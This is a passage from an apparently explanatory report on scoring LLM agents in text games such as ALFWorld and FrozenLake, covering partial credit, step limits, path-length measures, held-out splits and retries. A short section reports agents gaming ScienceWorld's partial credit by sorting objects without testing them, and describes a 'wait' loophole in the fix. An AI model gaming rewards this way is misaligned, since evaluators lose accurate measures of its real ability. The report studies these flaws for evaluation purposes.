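| Planner | 91.8% | 10.42 |
| ReAct with facts | 98.5% | 8.53 |
| ReAct | 100% | 5.00 |
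| Reflexion | 92.5% | 4.36 |

ReAct solved every task at least once, while the planner never solved 11 of them. But the planner's return was twice as high, because on many tasks it found a short solution and repeated it. The share of tasks solved is a better measure of which household tasks an agent can do, because the return also measures how quickly the agent can repeat a task once it has found a solution.

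### Partial credit for goal conditions

Some benchmarks give partial credit to distinguish near misses from runs that achieved little. ALFRED reports goal-condition success, the share of the goal's conditions that the agent met. Shridhar and colleagues give the example "put a hot potato on the countertop", which has three conditions: heat some object, put a potato on the countertop, and put a heated potato on the countertop. An agent that puts a cold potato on the countertop meets one of the three and scores 1/3.

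The ALFWorld paper reports both the success rate and the share of goal conditions met for BUTLER in the simulator. Across all tasks in unfamiliar rooms, BUTLER succeeded 10 percent of the time and met 20 percent of the goal conditions. The second figure is useful when the first is 0. On tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp in unfamiliar rooms, neither BUTLER nor a version trained only on recorded demonstrations ever succeeded, but BUTLER got further, meeting 15 percent of the goal conditions compared with 6 percent for the other version.

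On Pick Two & Place, the agents are closer on partial credit than on task completion. BUTLER met 30 percent of the conditions and completed 8 percent of the tasks, while the version trained on demonstrations met 26 percent of the conditions and completed no tasks. Placing one of the two objects earns much of the credit, so an agent can earn partial credit on many tasks without finishing any.

Partial credit can also put runs in the wrong order. Suppose the program checks the potato conditions at the end of the episode, and a cold potato is on the countertop at the start:

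| Run | Something heated | Potato on countertop | Hot potato on countertop | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent does nothing | no | yes | no | 1/3 |
| It heats a tomato and leaves the potato alone | yes | yes | no | 2/3 |
| It heats the only potato and runs out of steps on the way back | yes | no | no | 1/3 |

The agent in the last row was one command from success, but it scores no more than the agent that did nothing and half as much as the agent that heated the wrong food. It had to undo a condition that was already met in order to heat the potato. An average of such scores can rise because agents heat the wrong food more often.

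### Progress through subgoals

AgentBoard, a 2024 suite of tests for LLM agents that includes ALFWorld, reports a progress rate. For tasks with subgoals, this is the largest share of subgoals the agent has met at any one point in the episode so far, so it doesn't fall if the agent later undoes one. If the subgoals for the potato task were to pick up a potato, heat it and put it on the countertop, the agent that ran out of steps would get 2/3 and the other two would get 0.

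That order is sensible, but it depends on somebody choosing good subgoals for each task. If the subgoals follow one route, an agent that takes a different route gets less credit until it reaches the goal. Finding the potato is often the longest part of the task, and these three subgoals give no credit for searching.

A grid seems to offer an easier measure, the distance to the goal. On the earlier 5×5 board whose only safe route takes 16 moves, this measure can reward the wrong move:

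```
S F F F F
H H H H F
F F F F F
F H H H H
F F F F G
```

After the first six moves of that route, four to the right and two down, the agent stands two squares above the goal with a hole in between. Counting rows and columns, it has covered six of the eight squares between start and goal, or 75 percent. If it steps down into the hole, its progress rises to 88 percent even though the episode ends in failure. The correct move is left, which lowers its progress to 63 percent. It is better to measure progress along the shortest safe path. The agent has made 6 of that path's 16 moves, or 38 percent, and each correct move raises its score.

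### Rewards along the way

CrafterMini, the crafting game from Holt and colleagues, has staged rewards. A wood pickaxe earns 10 points, a stone pickaxe 20, and an iron pickaxe, which ends the episode, 50. Each step subtracts 1 point. With a sparse reward for the iron pickaxe alone, an agent that always makes a stone pickaxe but never finds enough iron would score 0, the same as an agent that wanders about. With staged rewards, an agent that makes a wood and a stone pickaxe in each of three 100-step episodes gets a return of 3 × 30 − 300 = −210. The random agent averaged −289, equivalent to making about one wood pickaxe in 300 steps.

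Over a fixed budget of 300 steps, every agent loses exactly 300 points to the step penalty, so the penalty lowers all returns equally and can't change their order. A step penalty in TextFrozenLake would likewise leave the wall-walker ahead of ReAct. The penalty would reward efficiency if the evaluator averaged over episodes instead, because agents that finished sooner would lose fewer points.

Staged rewards also depend on the designer's idea of the right route. Holt and colleagues describe the wood and stone pickaxes as necessary for the iron one. In their published recipes, though, the stone pickaxe requires only wood and stone, not a wood pickaxe. If the recipes are complete, the agent gets 10 points for making a wood pickaxe it doesn't need.

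Agents in training can learn to collect partial credit without doing the task. The ScienceWorld simulator awards points as the agent completes parts of an experiment. In one kind of task, the agent must find out whether an object conducts electricity and then put it in the matching box. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, an agent can get credit for the classification by selecting the object and moving it to a box without testing anything.

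The researchers responded with two penalties. If a task requires an experiment and the agent scores at least 0.5 without using any experimental command, they multiply the score by 0.25, so 0.6 becomes 0.15. This rule doesn't apply to tasks that only require finding or classifying something. If the score becomes positive but never improves after that and ends below 1, they halve it. The second rule targets agents that guess, or that complete an early subgoal and then idle.

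Under the published rule, an agent could avoid the larger discount by waiting once before putting the object in a box, because wait counts as an experimental command, along with connect, activate, deactivate, use, mix and pour. The halving rule can also unfairly penalize an agent that completes one real stage of an experiment and then gets stuck. The researchers subtract 0.1 if the model writes out its reasoning in fewer than half of its turns, and add up to 0.05 for using a variety of commands. Two agents that reach the same state in the simulator can therefore receive different rewards, and neither reward is directly comparable with an ordinary ScienceWorld score.

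## Step limits and measures of wasted moves

A FrozenLake agent that walks back and forth between two safe squares never reaches the goal or falls into a hole, so without a step limit its episode would never end. The limit also affects the score. Under a sparse reward, an agent that needs one more command than the limit allows gets 0, so two evaluators who give the same agent the same games can report quite different success rates if their limits differ.

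### How generous the limits are

The table compares some step limits with the length of the shortest solution, which is the number of actions an agent would need if it knew everything and made no mistakes.

| Environment | Step limit | Shortest solution | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrozenLake, Gymnasium's default 4×4 map | 100 | 6 | 17 |
| FrozenLake, Gymnasium's default 8×8 map | 200 | 14 | 14 |
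| ALFWorld | usually 50 | about 6 on average in twelve games | 8 |
| TextFrozenLake, 4×4 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| FrozenLake in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, the 7×7 board shown earlier | 10 | 5 | 2 |

Even the seemingly generous step limits in the Farama Foundation's documentation reduce success on slippery ice. On the default 4×4 map, the best player's success rate, calculated from the odds of slipping, falls from 82 percent with unlimited time to about 74 percent within 100 steps. About one player in ten is still on the ice when the episode stops, and most of them would eventually have reached the goal. A separate time-limit wrapper applies the limit, so a text version that copies only the game's rules has no limit until its designer adds one.

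Yao and colleagues report that ALFWorld's longest tasks take more than 50 commands, so even an expert would fail them under a limit of 50.

Holt and colleagues limit a TextFrozenLake episode on an N×N board to 8 × (N − 1) steps, four times the 2 × (N − 1) moves needed to cross an empty board. Their safe routes only go right and down, so the limit is always four times the shortest solution. The formula would be unreliable on boards with detours, because the limit grows with the board's width, while the length of a winding corridor can grow with its area. On a 17×17 board, a corridor that runs from side to side all the way down takes 160 moves, but the formula allows only 128.

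*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* allows ten turns with one move per turn, the tightest limit in the table. Boards whose shortest safe route is longer than ten moves can't be solved, so a generator for this version has to check how long the route is as well as whether one exists.

### Searching ten cabinets

The effect of a step limit on the score depends on how much searching the task requires. In the earlier example of an object hidden in one of ten closed cabinets, an agent that never checks the same cabinet twice needs 11 actions on average and 20 at worst. An agent that knew where the object was would need 2.

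Unlike the methodical agent, a forgetful one picks one of the ten cabinets at random every time, including those it has already checked. For simplicity, every check takes two actions.

| Step limit | Methodical agent succeeds | Forgetful agent succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 30% | 27% |
| 10 | 50% | 41% |
| 20 | 100% | 65% |
| 50 | 100% | 93% |
| 100 | 100% | over 99% |

With a limit of 100 actions, the two agents look the same, because blind search nearly always succeeds if it has enough time. With a limit of 6, they again look much the same, but both do badly, and the methodical agent fails 70 percent of the time even though it makes no mistakes. The gap is widest at 20 actions, which is just enough for one complete search. One PDDL-based benchmark sets its limit at three times the shortest plan, which might be ample for an agent that can see everything but would allow only 6 actions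 in this example.

If the agent doesn't know the step limit, an evaluator can run the benchmark once with a long limit, record how many steps each success took, and calculate the success rate for every shorter limit.

*Failing to Explore* (2026) tested models at several budgets and compared them with simple programs that explore first and then use what they found. The programs scored higher on every task at every budget, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of limit. In one task, HillSearch, the model queries points to find the highest value. Models often settled on a local peak early and spent most of the remaining budget on points close to it, so a longer limit does little to help agents that search this way.

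### Comparing the agent's path with the shortest one

A success rate treats an agent that opens one cabinet and an agent that opens ten as equal, provided both finish in time. Success weighted by path length (SPL), which Peter Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2018 for agents that navigate through rooms, also counts the actions:

SPL = (1/N) · Σᵢ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest solution, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. A success by the shortest path scores 1, and a success by a path twice as long scores 0.5. An agent that always succeeds by a path twice the shortest length therefore has the same SPL as one that succeeds by the shortest path in half the episodes and fails in the rest.

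In the cabinet example, the methodical agent's SPL is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10)/10, or about 0.29. This score makes the agent look as if it wastes most of its effort, although it searches as well as any agent could. If it knew that half the probability lay on one cabinet, as in an earlier example, its SPL would be about 0.61, even if it searched no more carefully. Comparison with the shortest path penalizes exploration that no agent could have avoided, so a low SPL in ALFWorld is weak evidence of bad planning.

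Holt and colleagues report a simpler measure, the number of steps per success. Their planner takes 6.00 steps on the 4×4 TextFrozenLake board, the fewest possible. On a hidden board the agent almost always falls a few times before it finds the route, so the figure must leave out most of those early failures. The measure is undefined for the plain ReAct agent, which never reached the goal.

### Measuring how far a failed run got

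*DetourBench* (2026) extends the comparison to failed episodes. For each task, a program searches every reachable state and finds L, the smallest number of actions that solves the task with full knowledge. When an episode stops after C actions, the program also computes the residual work R, the smallest number of further actions that would have finished the task. The benchmark reports, among other measures:

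- attainment = L / C, for successful episodes only;
- progress = 1 − R / L;
- detour = (C + R − L) / L.

For example, in the ALFWorld mug game at the start of this report, the agent issued eight commands, and only the visit to the countertop was unnecessary, so L is 7. The other two rows are failures, which count as 0 in a success rate.

| Run | C | R | Attainment | Progress | Detour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
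| The agent finishes the task | 8 | 0 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.14 |
| The limit stops it just after it washes the mug | 6 | 2 | none | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| It tries to open the countertop 50 times | 50 | 7 | none | 0 | 7.14 |

The first two runs have the same detour because each contains one wasted command. A fall into a hole in FrozenLake would have no residual work, since no number of further moves could repair it. *DetourBench* counts such irreversible mistakes separately.

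*DetourBench* consists of record searches rather than household games. The agent opens documents on subjects such as software advisories, freight schedules or customs rulings, then commits to a decision. Each document can reveal the names of others or a credential that gives access to them. The agent can open any document whose name it knows from anywhere, much like "go to" in ALFWorld. The step limit is 1.5 times L, the number of actions the task needs, rounded up, so a task that needs 12 actions allows 18.

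Five models attempted 25 tasks three times each, 375 episodes in all.

| Model | Tasks solved | Attainment on solved tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 0.890 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.3% | 0.803 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.0% | 0.806 |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.7% | 0.836 |

GLM-5.2 solved the fewest tasks but used fewer extra actions on its successes than DeepSeek or Qwen. This was also true on the thirteen tasks that all five models solved, so the difference doesn't come only from GLM succeeding on easier tasks. Attainment falls in a narrow range partly because an agent fails if it exceeds the step budget of about 1.5 times the minimum number of actions, so no success can have an attainment much below 0.67.

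Of the 99 failed episodes, 95 ran out of budget. These ended a median of three actions from the goal, and 47 were within two. If every episode had allowed two more actions and the agents had used them perfectly, overall success would have risen from 74 percent to 86 percent. The success rates therefore depend heavily on the budget multiplier of 1.5, and the study did not try other values. Repeated and invalid actions made up only 7.6 percent of the steps in the episodes that ran out of budget. The agents mostly used their budget on documents they had not read before, which may have been reasonable checks of similar-looking candidates.

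Runs on one freight task, with an L of 20 and a budget of 30 actions, failed in different ways. DeepSeek ended one run after 25 actions, when one more would have solved the task (progress 0.95, detour 0.30). In another run it used all 30 and was still three actions short of a solution (progress 0.85, detour 0.65). Qwen once followed a wrong plan that it could not undo.

Counting only repeated actions would miss much of this waste. All five models solved one software task every time, and it required at least 15 actions. Claude averaged 17.0 and GLM, which read irrelevant documents, averaged 21.7, though neither repeated an action or tried an invalid one. The researchers kept tasks partly because the models differed on them, so these gaps are probably larger than on a random set of tasks.

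The all-knowing program has less of an unfair advantage here than in the cabinet example, because the environment requires it to open every document the decision depends on. It still always picks the right candidate first. Even so, the researchers describe detour as excess compared with hindsight, and leave for future work a reference agent that has to search.

A second experiment suggests that some wasted moves depend on what the text tells the agent. It used 40 pairs of problems that were identical except that one version left out a sentence mentioning a view that shows the rules in force on a given date. The view was still available, with its address in the environment, but the success rate across four models fell by 41 points without the sentence. Where a model solved both versions, its attainment fell from 0.763 to 0.637. The shortest solution was the same in both versions, so these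 measures can't distinguish a poor plan from a missing hint.

### Counting only moves that no sensible strategy would make

In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) count a move as an error only if no reasonable strategy would produce it given what the agent has seen so far, rather than comparing the agent with one that knows everything.

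Their agent walks through a grid with a hidden layout. At each cell it learns its coordinates and which directions are open. Some cells contain task nodes, which depend on each other like the steps of a recipe, and the agent has to activate the last one. The nodes have random names such as D7UX, so knowledge of kitchens can't help. Which moves are useful depends on the situation:

| What the agent has found | Useful destinations | An error counts as |
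| --- | --- | --- |
| No node is ready to activate | unvisited cells it knows how to reach | exploration |
| The final node is ready | that node | exploitation |
| Other nodes are ready, and no unvisited cells remain | those nodes | exploitation |
| Other nodes are ready, and unvisited cells remain | either | both |

A move is an error if it neither reaches a useful destination nor brings the agent closer to one. This rule has a loophole. An agent midway between two unvisited cells can walk back and forth for ever, because each step brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore also track the agent's path since it last made progress. They compute

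S = (E − V + 1) + e + n,

where E is the number of different connections between cells that the agent has used and V the number of different cells it has visited, so that E − V + 1 counts closed loops. The term e counts crossings of a connection beyond the second, and n counts visits to a cell beyond the second. When there are several useful destinations, a move that increases S is also an error.

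Suppose an agent in the middle of a corridor steps up, back, down and back again. The fourth step brings it to the middle cell for the third time, so S rises to 1 and the step is an error. Every further step in this pattern is also an error. The rule allows two crossings because an agent that explores a dead end has to walk in and back out. By the same standard, a methodical search of the ten cabinets would contain no errors, however unlucky it was, while the forgetful agent would make an error each time it went back to an empty cabinet.

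The step limit is three times the number of open cells. An agent that explores by following each passage and backing out of dead ends visits every cell in fewer than two moves per cell. That leaves at least a third of the allowed moves for walking back to nodes it couldn't activate earlier.

The best of the 13 models solved every map. A linear fit of success against the logarithm of the exploration error rate explained 95 percent of the variation between models, while the same analysis for exploitation errors explained less than 1 percent. Park and colleagues point out that this partly follows from the design, because an agent that doesn't explore never finds the nodes it needs. Two models with perfect scores took different routes to known nodes. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to pass through unvisited cells, while Claude Opus 4.6 tended to avoid them even when the two routes were equally long.

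The largest improvements came from better record-keeping. Park and colleagues added a summary to the prompt that listed the visited cells, the reachable unvisited ones and the nodes ready to activate, all of which the agent could have worked out from its earlier observations. With the summary, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite solved 24 of 27 maps instead of 14, and GPT-4.1 solved 25 instead of 17. GPT-4.1's exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053, so most of its wasted moves seem to have come from losing track of where it had been rather than from a poor search strategy.

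The error rates are less suited to ranking models. Each rate is a share of the steps on which exploration or exploitation was possible, and the agent's path determines how many such steps there are. An error made when both were possible counts toward both rates, so the rates aren't independent.

Fixed thresholds are a simple but crude way to measure wasted moves. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) labels an ALFWorld run as looping if the agent repeats an action five times in a row, or if one action makes up at least half of its steps. It labels a run as redundant exploration if the agent makes eight unnecessary return visits to receptacles. An agent has more chances to make eight such visits in 50 steps than in 20, so the share of runs with this label will tend to rise with the step limit even if the agent's habits don't change.

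*Look Before You Leap* (2026) measures how much an agent explores when it has no task. The agent moves through ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, a crafting game, and its score is the share of checkpoints it covers. Training Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks reduced its average coverage from 28.5 to 18.8 percent. Rewarding task success may therefore teach an agent to explore less, and its success rate on familiar tasks would not reveal this.

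### Long histories and repeated commands

An agent's own transcript may cause some of its wasted moves. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* argues that language models imitate their earlier replies, including poor ones, as they would worked examples in a prompt.

In a maze experiment, the agent always started at the same position, but the four moves already in its transcript either led efficiently toward that position or went right, left, right, left. Each agent then had 60 steps. After the looping history, an agent that always saw the last six rounds scored 3.1, while an agent whose history grew to twelve rounds before the software cut it back to the latest round scored 32.8. The four planted moves soon dropped out of the six-round window, but by then the agent had added repetitions of its own.

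They also compared ways of handling the history across eight text environments, including ALFWorld and FrozenLake. These are the scores before any extra training:

| Model | History in the prompt | ALFWorld | FrozenLake | Average of eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | everything | 61.0 | 63.5 | 54.4 |
| | last six rounds | 68.2 | 67.5 | 64.9 |
| | cut back at twelve | 67.7 | 67.5 | 68.9 |
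| GPT-4o-mini | everything | 62.0 | 87.2 | 64.6 |
| | last six rounds | 52.5 | 89.4 | 66.0 |
| | cut back at twelve | 54.5 | 92.0 | 71.1 |

On average, both models did worst with the full history, but on ALFWorld GPT-4o-mini did best with it, by several points. This is probably because old replies in ALFWorld are the only record of which cabinets were empty. In the ten-cabinet search, an agent whose history shrinks to one round after twelve rounds would have checked about six cabinets by then. It would forget most of them and from then on search much like the forgetful agent.

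As the conversation grows, models pay increasing attention to the words at the same position in their earlier replies. The study doesn't prove that this causes the drop in scores. The maze experiment is stronger evidence that models imitate their earlier replies, because only the transcript differed.

One study varied the step limit from a quarter of the standard length to one and a half times it. In long episodes, periodically cutting back the history worked better than keeping a sliding window of recent rounds. A higher step limit gives an agent more chances to succeed, but it also produces a longer transcript, and an agent that imitates its own mistakes may use the extra steps to repeat them.

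## Held-out tasks, new boards and repeated attempts

An agent that reaches the goal on a board it has seen before may be recalling the route instead of planning it. Evaluators therefore keep some tasks, called a held-out split, out of training and tuning and use them only for the final test. The strength of the resulting evidence depends on how these tasks differ from the training tasks, how many there are, and how many attempts the agent gets at each.

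### Familiar rooms and new ones

Shridhar and colleagues built ALFWorld with 3,553 training games and two held-out sets, called seen and unseen. The 140 seen games take place in rooms from the training set and repeat its combinations of task, object, receptacle and room, but the locations and number of objects differ. For example, an agent that trained with three pencils in a drawer might find two on a shelf. All 134 unseen games take place in rooms that are not in the training set.

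| | 140 seen games | 134 unseen games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Room and its receptacles | as in training | new |
| Pairing of object and destination | as in training | sometimes new |
| Places and numbers of objects | rearranged | new |
| Task types, kinds of object, commands, wording of replies | as in training | as in training |

A new room changes less in text than in images, because a text agent mostly has to deal with a different list of receptacles. In Shridhar and colleagues' tests, the success rate of their text agent, BUTLER, fell from 40 percent in familiar rooms to 37 percent in new ones. Two agents that used image features from the 3D simulator dropped more, one from 10.0 to 6.0 percent and the other from 11.4 to 4.5 percent.

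"Unseen" in ALFWorld therefore means a new room but the same chores as in training. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), a study of agents that store lessons from earlier tasks, tests on ALFWorld's 134 unseen games and on PlanCraft, a crafting benchmark whose unseen set requires items that were never a target in training. The harder test set in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone apps, requires apps that are missing from training. Good results on all three would be better evidence of general skill than a high ALFWorld score alone.

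Some researchers merge the two ALFWorld sets. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026), which studies a memory shared by several agents, treats them as one held-out set of 274 tasks and fills the memory from the 3,553 training games. A merged score can hide weak performance on unseen games. An agent that solved 90 percent of the seen games and 70 percent of the unseen ones would score about 80 percent, the same as an agent that solved 80 percent of each. Separate scores matter for a shared memory because notes about a particular kitchen can help only in that kitchen.

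### Choosing the best of eight

The way Shridhar and colleagues arrived at BUTLER's scores of 40 and 37 percent still matters, though the scores are now mainly of historical interest. They trained each version of the agent with eight random seeds and reported one of the eight. For one set of results they picked the seed with the best training score, and for another the seed with the best score on the held-out games, chosen separately for seen and unseen games. The table gives text-game success rates in percent, with seen games before the slash and unseen games after it. The first six rows come from agents trained on one task type each.

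| Task type | Held-out games | Seed picked by training score | Seed picked by held-out score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick & Place | 35 / 24 | 61 / 46 | 69 / 50 |
| Examine in Light | 13 / 18 | 39 / 22 | 69 / 39 |
| Clean & Place | 27 / 31 | 44 / 39 | 67 / 74 |
| Heat & Place | 16 / 23 | 81 / 74 | 88 / 83 |
| Cool & Place | 25 / 21 | 60 / 100 | 76 / 91 |
| Pick Two & Place | 24 / 17 | 29 / 24 | 54 / 65 |
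| One agent for all six | 140 / 134 | 40 / 37 | 40 / 35 |

Averaged over the six specialist agents, picking the seed by held-out score adds about 18 points in familiar rooms and 16 in unseen ones, but it makes no visible difference to the agent trained on all six task types. Two of the scores in unseen rooms are lower when the seed is picked this way, which should be impossible if both columns came from the same test runs. The right-hand column averages three evaluation runs, so ordinary variation between runs may explain the lower scores.

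Picking a winner by its test score inflates the result even if all the candidates are equally good. Suppose eight agents would each solve 37 percent of such games in the long run. On 134 games, luck gives each score a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the best of the eight scores will be about 6 points too high on average. The effect is smaller near the top of the scale, but eight agents with a true rate of 95 percent would still typically produce a best score of 97 or 98.

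Choosing a prompt can have the same effect. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the best of six ReAct prompts scored 14 points above the average. Luck would account for about 5 of those points, so some prompts were probably better than others. The average is still the safer estimate of how a newly written prompt would score. An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing the prompt on the 140 seen games and reporting its score on the 134 unseen ones.

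The drop from 40 to 37 percent is about half a standard error, too small to show that new rooms are harder. BUTLER also showed little sign of memorizing its training games. Without beam search, it solved 16 percent of them, a slightly smaller share than in either held-out set. Agents trained on fewer games did overfit, quickly reaching high training scores but scoring zero on the held-out games.

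### How much 134 games can show

One game out of 134 is worth 0.75 percentage points, so a reported rise from 96.3 to 97.0 percent is a single extra game. A 95 percent interval shows how far a score could be from the agent's long-run success rate on games of the same kind. One good way to compute it keeps every rate q for which the observed score is not surprising:

|x/134 − q| ≤ 1.96 · √(q(1 − q)/134),

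where x is the number of games solved. For Reflexion's 130 solved games this gives about 93 to 99 percent.

| Games solved | Score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 89.6% | 83% to 94% |
| 125 | 93.3% | 88% to 96% |
| 130 | 97.0% | 93% to 99% |
| 134 | 100% | 97% to 100% |

Even a perfect score is compatible with an agent that fails one game in forty.

Two agents usually play the same 134 games, so a fairer comparison looks only at the games where their results differ. Suppose agent A solves 130 and agent B solves 125. The evidence that A is better is strongest if A solved every game B solved and five more. If the agents were equally good, each of those five games would be equally likely to favor either agent, and all five would favor the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6 percent, just above the usual 5 percent threshold. When each agent plays once, a lead must therefore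 be at least six games, or 4.5 points, to pass the threshold, and a six-game lead passes only if the weaker agent solved nothing that the stronger one missed.

Scores for single task types are much less certain. Pick Two & Place has 17 unseen games, so one game is worth almost 6 points, and a score of 16 out of 17 has an interval from 73 to 99 percent. This task type also makes up 23 percent of the training games but 13 percent of the unseen ones, so an agent that is weak at finding two objects loses less on the test than it would on the training mix.

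The intervals above treat the games as independent, which makes them a little too narrow. ALFWorld has only 120 rooms, and the training games use many of them, so the 134 unseen games must share rooms. One kitchen with an awkward set of drawers could make an agent fail several games. Running each game five times would average out the model's own randomness, but it would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing on so few rooms.

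### What a new frozen lake tests

FrozenLake can generate a new test board from each new random seed. If the board is large enough, the agent can't have memorized a correct route. But a new seed leaves the size, share of holes, symbols and rules unchanged, so it tests whether the agent can apply a familiar method to another map. For example, 4×4 boards with the start and goal in opposite corners never require a detour, however many are generated.

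The table ranks changes by how much of a learned method they disturb. The ranking is based on reasoning rather than test results, so a change may be harder or easier for a particular model than its rank suggests.

| Change between training and test | What still works | What the agent has to do differently |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New board from the same generator | everything except a remembered route | read a new map |
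| Larger board | the rules and the method | keep track of more squares, plan longer routes and sometimes detours |
| Slippery ice | the map and the goal | choose moves by their risks, and replan after each slide |
| New symbols | the rules, once the agent knows the code | work out or look up what each letter means |
| Changed rules | reading the map | drop habits that used to earn the reward |

A conventional search program would handle the first two changes without modification, but slippery ice needs a different calculation. New symbols are trivial if the prompt explains them. If it doesn't, the agent has to learn them by acting, which can use up whole attempts on a board where a wrong step ends the episode.

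### Training on one lake and testing on another

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* stays in the top row of that table. It trains on 10,000 generated boards and tests on 100 others from the same generator. The generator draws the board's width uniformly from 2 to 9 tiles and the chance that a tile is ice from 0.6 to 0.85. Start and goal squares are random, and there is no slipping. The prompt omits the rules, and the boards use the same abstract letters as in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, so the model has 10,000 boards on which to learn what the letters mean before the test. Swapping the letters for hole and ice on the test boards would show whether the model had learned to discover rules or had learned only these particular rules.

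The researchers describe the 100 test boards as disjoint from the training boards, but this is hard to achieve with small boards. A 2×2 board has only 44 solvable layouts, and about 1,250 of the 10,000 training boards would be that size, enough to cover practically all 44. So either the test set contains almost no 2×2 boards, or roughly one test board in eight is a copy of a training board.

About 5 percent of randomly placed start and goal pairs on these board sizes are more than eight moves apart, even ignoring holes, so the eight-move limit makes some boards unsolvable unless they are filtered out. The researchers kept only Sokoban puzzles that can be solved in at most eight moves, but they describe no such check for FrozenLake. If there was none, the 0.94 that Qwen3-4B reached with written reflection is close to the highest possible score. That is eight points higher than it scored when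 trained on the reward alone, but the gap is about two standard errors on 100 boards, so it is suggestive at best. The same model's gap on Sokoban is far too large to be luck.

Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025), in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, tested larger changes. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on either non-slippery 4×4 lakes, where each tile is a hole with probability 0.2, or Snake, in which the player steers a growing snake towards apples. They then tested each agent on both games and on a variant of each. The FrozenLake variant had slippery ice with the standard odds. In the Snake variant, eating an apple lost the player a point instead of earning one, and the prompt described the apples as poisonous. The figures are average rewards over eight training runs, each tested on 50 episodes.

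| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrozenLake | FrozenLake, not slippery | −0.16 | 0.57 |
| | FrozenLake, slippery | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| | Snake | −2.70 | −2.67 |
| | Snake, poisoned apples | −3.30 | −3.31 |
| Snake | Snake | −2.61 | −1.49 |
| | Snake, poisoned apples | −3.30 | −3.51 |
| | FrozenLake, not slippery | −0.21 | 0.05 |
| | FrozenLake, slippery | 0.02 | 0.13 |

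These figures are average points per episode, not success rates. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and each invalid reply subtracts half a point, so a FrozenLake average can be negative. An average of 0.57 means that the agent reached the goal in at least 57 percent of episodes. The untrained 72-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 0.38 without slipping and 0.09 with it, both lower than the small model's scores.

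Part of the drop from 0.57 to 0.23 on slippery ice is unavoidable, because even a perfect player sometimes slides into a hole. Dilkes and colleagues did not run a perfect player on their random boards, so their results don't show how much of the drop came from poor choices. Slipping may also have helped the agent by keeping it from getting stuck. At test time the model saw only the current state and always wrote its most probable reply, so on firm ice an agent that walked into the edge of the board would get the same prompt and repeat the move until time ran out. On slippery ice it would soon slide somewhere else.

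Training on FrozenLake did not improve results on Snake. Training on Snake slightly improved results on FrozenLake, perhaps because both games involve moving on a grid towards rewards and away from hazards. The eight agents trained on Snake averaged 0.13 on slippery ice. Dilkes and colleagues highlight the best of them, which scored 0.32, but that score comes from only 50 episodes and is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

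The variant with poisoned apples is a more informative test because the trained habit is harmful there. The best Snake agent did considerably worse on it than the model it started from, although the prompt included a warning about the apples. The average decline over the eight runs was only 0.21, well within the variation between runs, so it is uncertain how common the failure is. An agent that ignores a rule in its prompt because training rewarded the opposite isn't planning in the sense this report uses, and testing it on new seeds of ordinary Snake would not reveal the failure.

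### One attempt, several attempts or many

Researchers also use "success on ALFWorld" for results of quite different procedures.

| Procedure | What the agent keeps from earlier attempts | What the score counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt per game (ReAct) | nothing | games solved at once |
| Retries after failure (Reflexion) | short written lessons | games solved in any of up to 12 rounds |
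| Repeated episodes on one fixed world (Holt and colleagues) | facts or lessons, depending on the agent | total reward in 300 steps, or games solved at least once |

Retrying raises a score even if the agent learns nothing. Suppose an agent solves half the games with probability 0.9 on each attempt and the other half with probability 0.2. It solves 55 percent on a single attempt. If it retries its failures for 12 rounds, with independent attempts, it solves 97 percent, the same percentage as Reflexion's 130 out of 134.

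Shinn and colleagues controlled for this by giving plain ReAct the same retries without the lessons. ReAct stopped improving between the sixth and seventh rounds, and Reflexion finished 22 points ahead, so the lessons helped. The plateau also shows that ReAct's failures weren't independent. The same games went wrong repeatedly, and ReAct's most common mistake was to act as if it was holding an object when it wasn't.

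Their software ended an attempt and started another if the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. An agent could therefore take up to about 360 actions on one game over the 12 rounds, compared with the 50 that a single attempt usually allows.

Each new attempt restarts the same game with the objects in the same places, so a lesson from one attempt can contain information about the hidden state. Shinn and colleagues list this among the benefits of memory, because an agent can search a room thoroughly over several attempts. In the example of the mug in one of ten closed cabinets, suppose the limit lets the agent check three cabinets per attempt. The table shows the chance that it has found the mug by the end of each attempt.

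| Attempts | Remembers which cabinets were empty | Forgets, and picks three at random | Forgets, and always checks the same three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 51% | 30% |
| 3 | 90% | 66% | 30% |
| 4 | 100% | 76% | 30% |

All three agents search equally well within an attempt, and their scores are the same after the first one. Later differences come entirely from what they carry over between attempts. Carrying information over is a useful skill, but an evaluator who wants to know how an agent would do in a kitchen it enters once should use the first-attempt score.

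Holt and colleagues give the agent 300 steps in one world, enough for at least six attempts at each ALFWorld game with the usual limit of 50 steps. The share of games that an agent solves at least once this way can't be compared with a first-attempt score.

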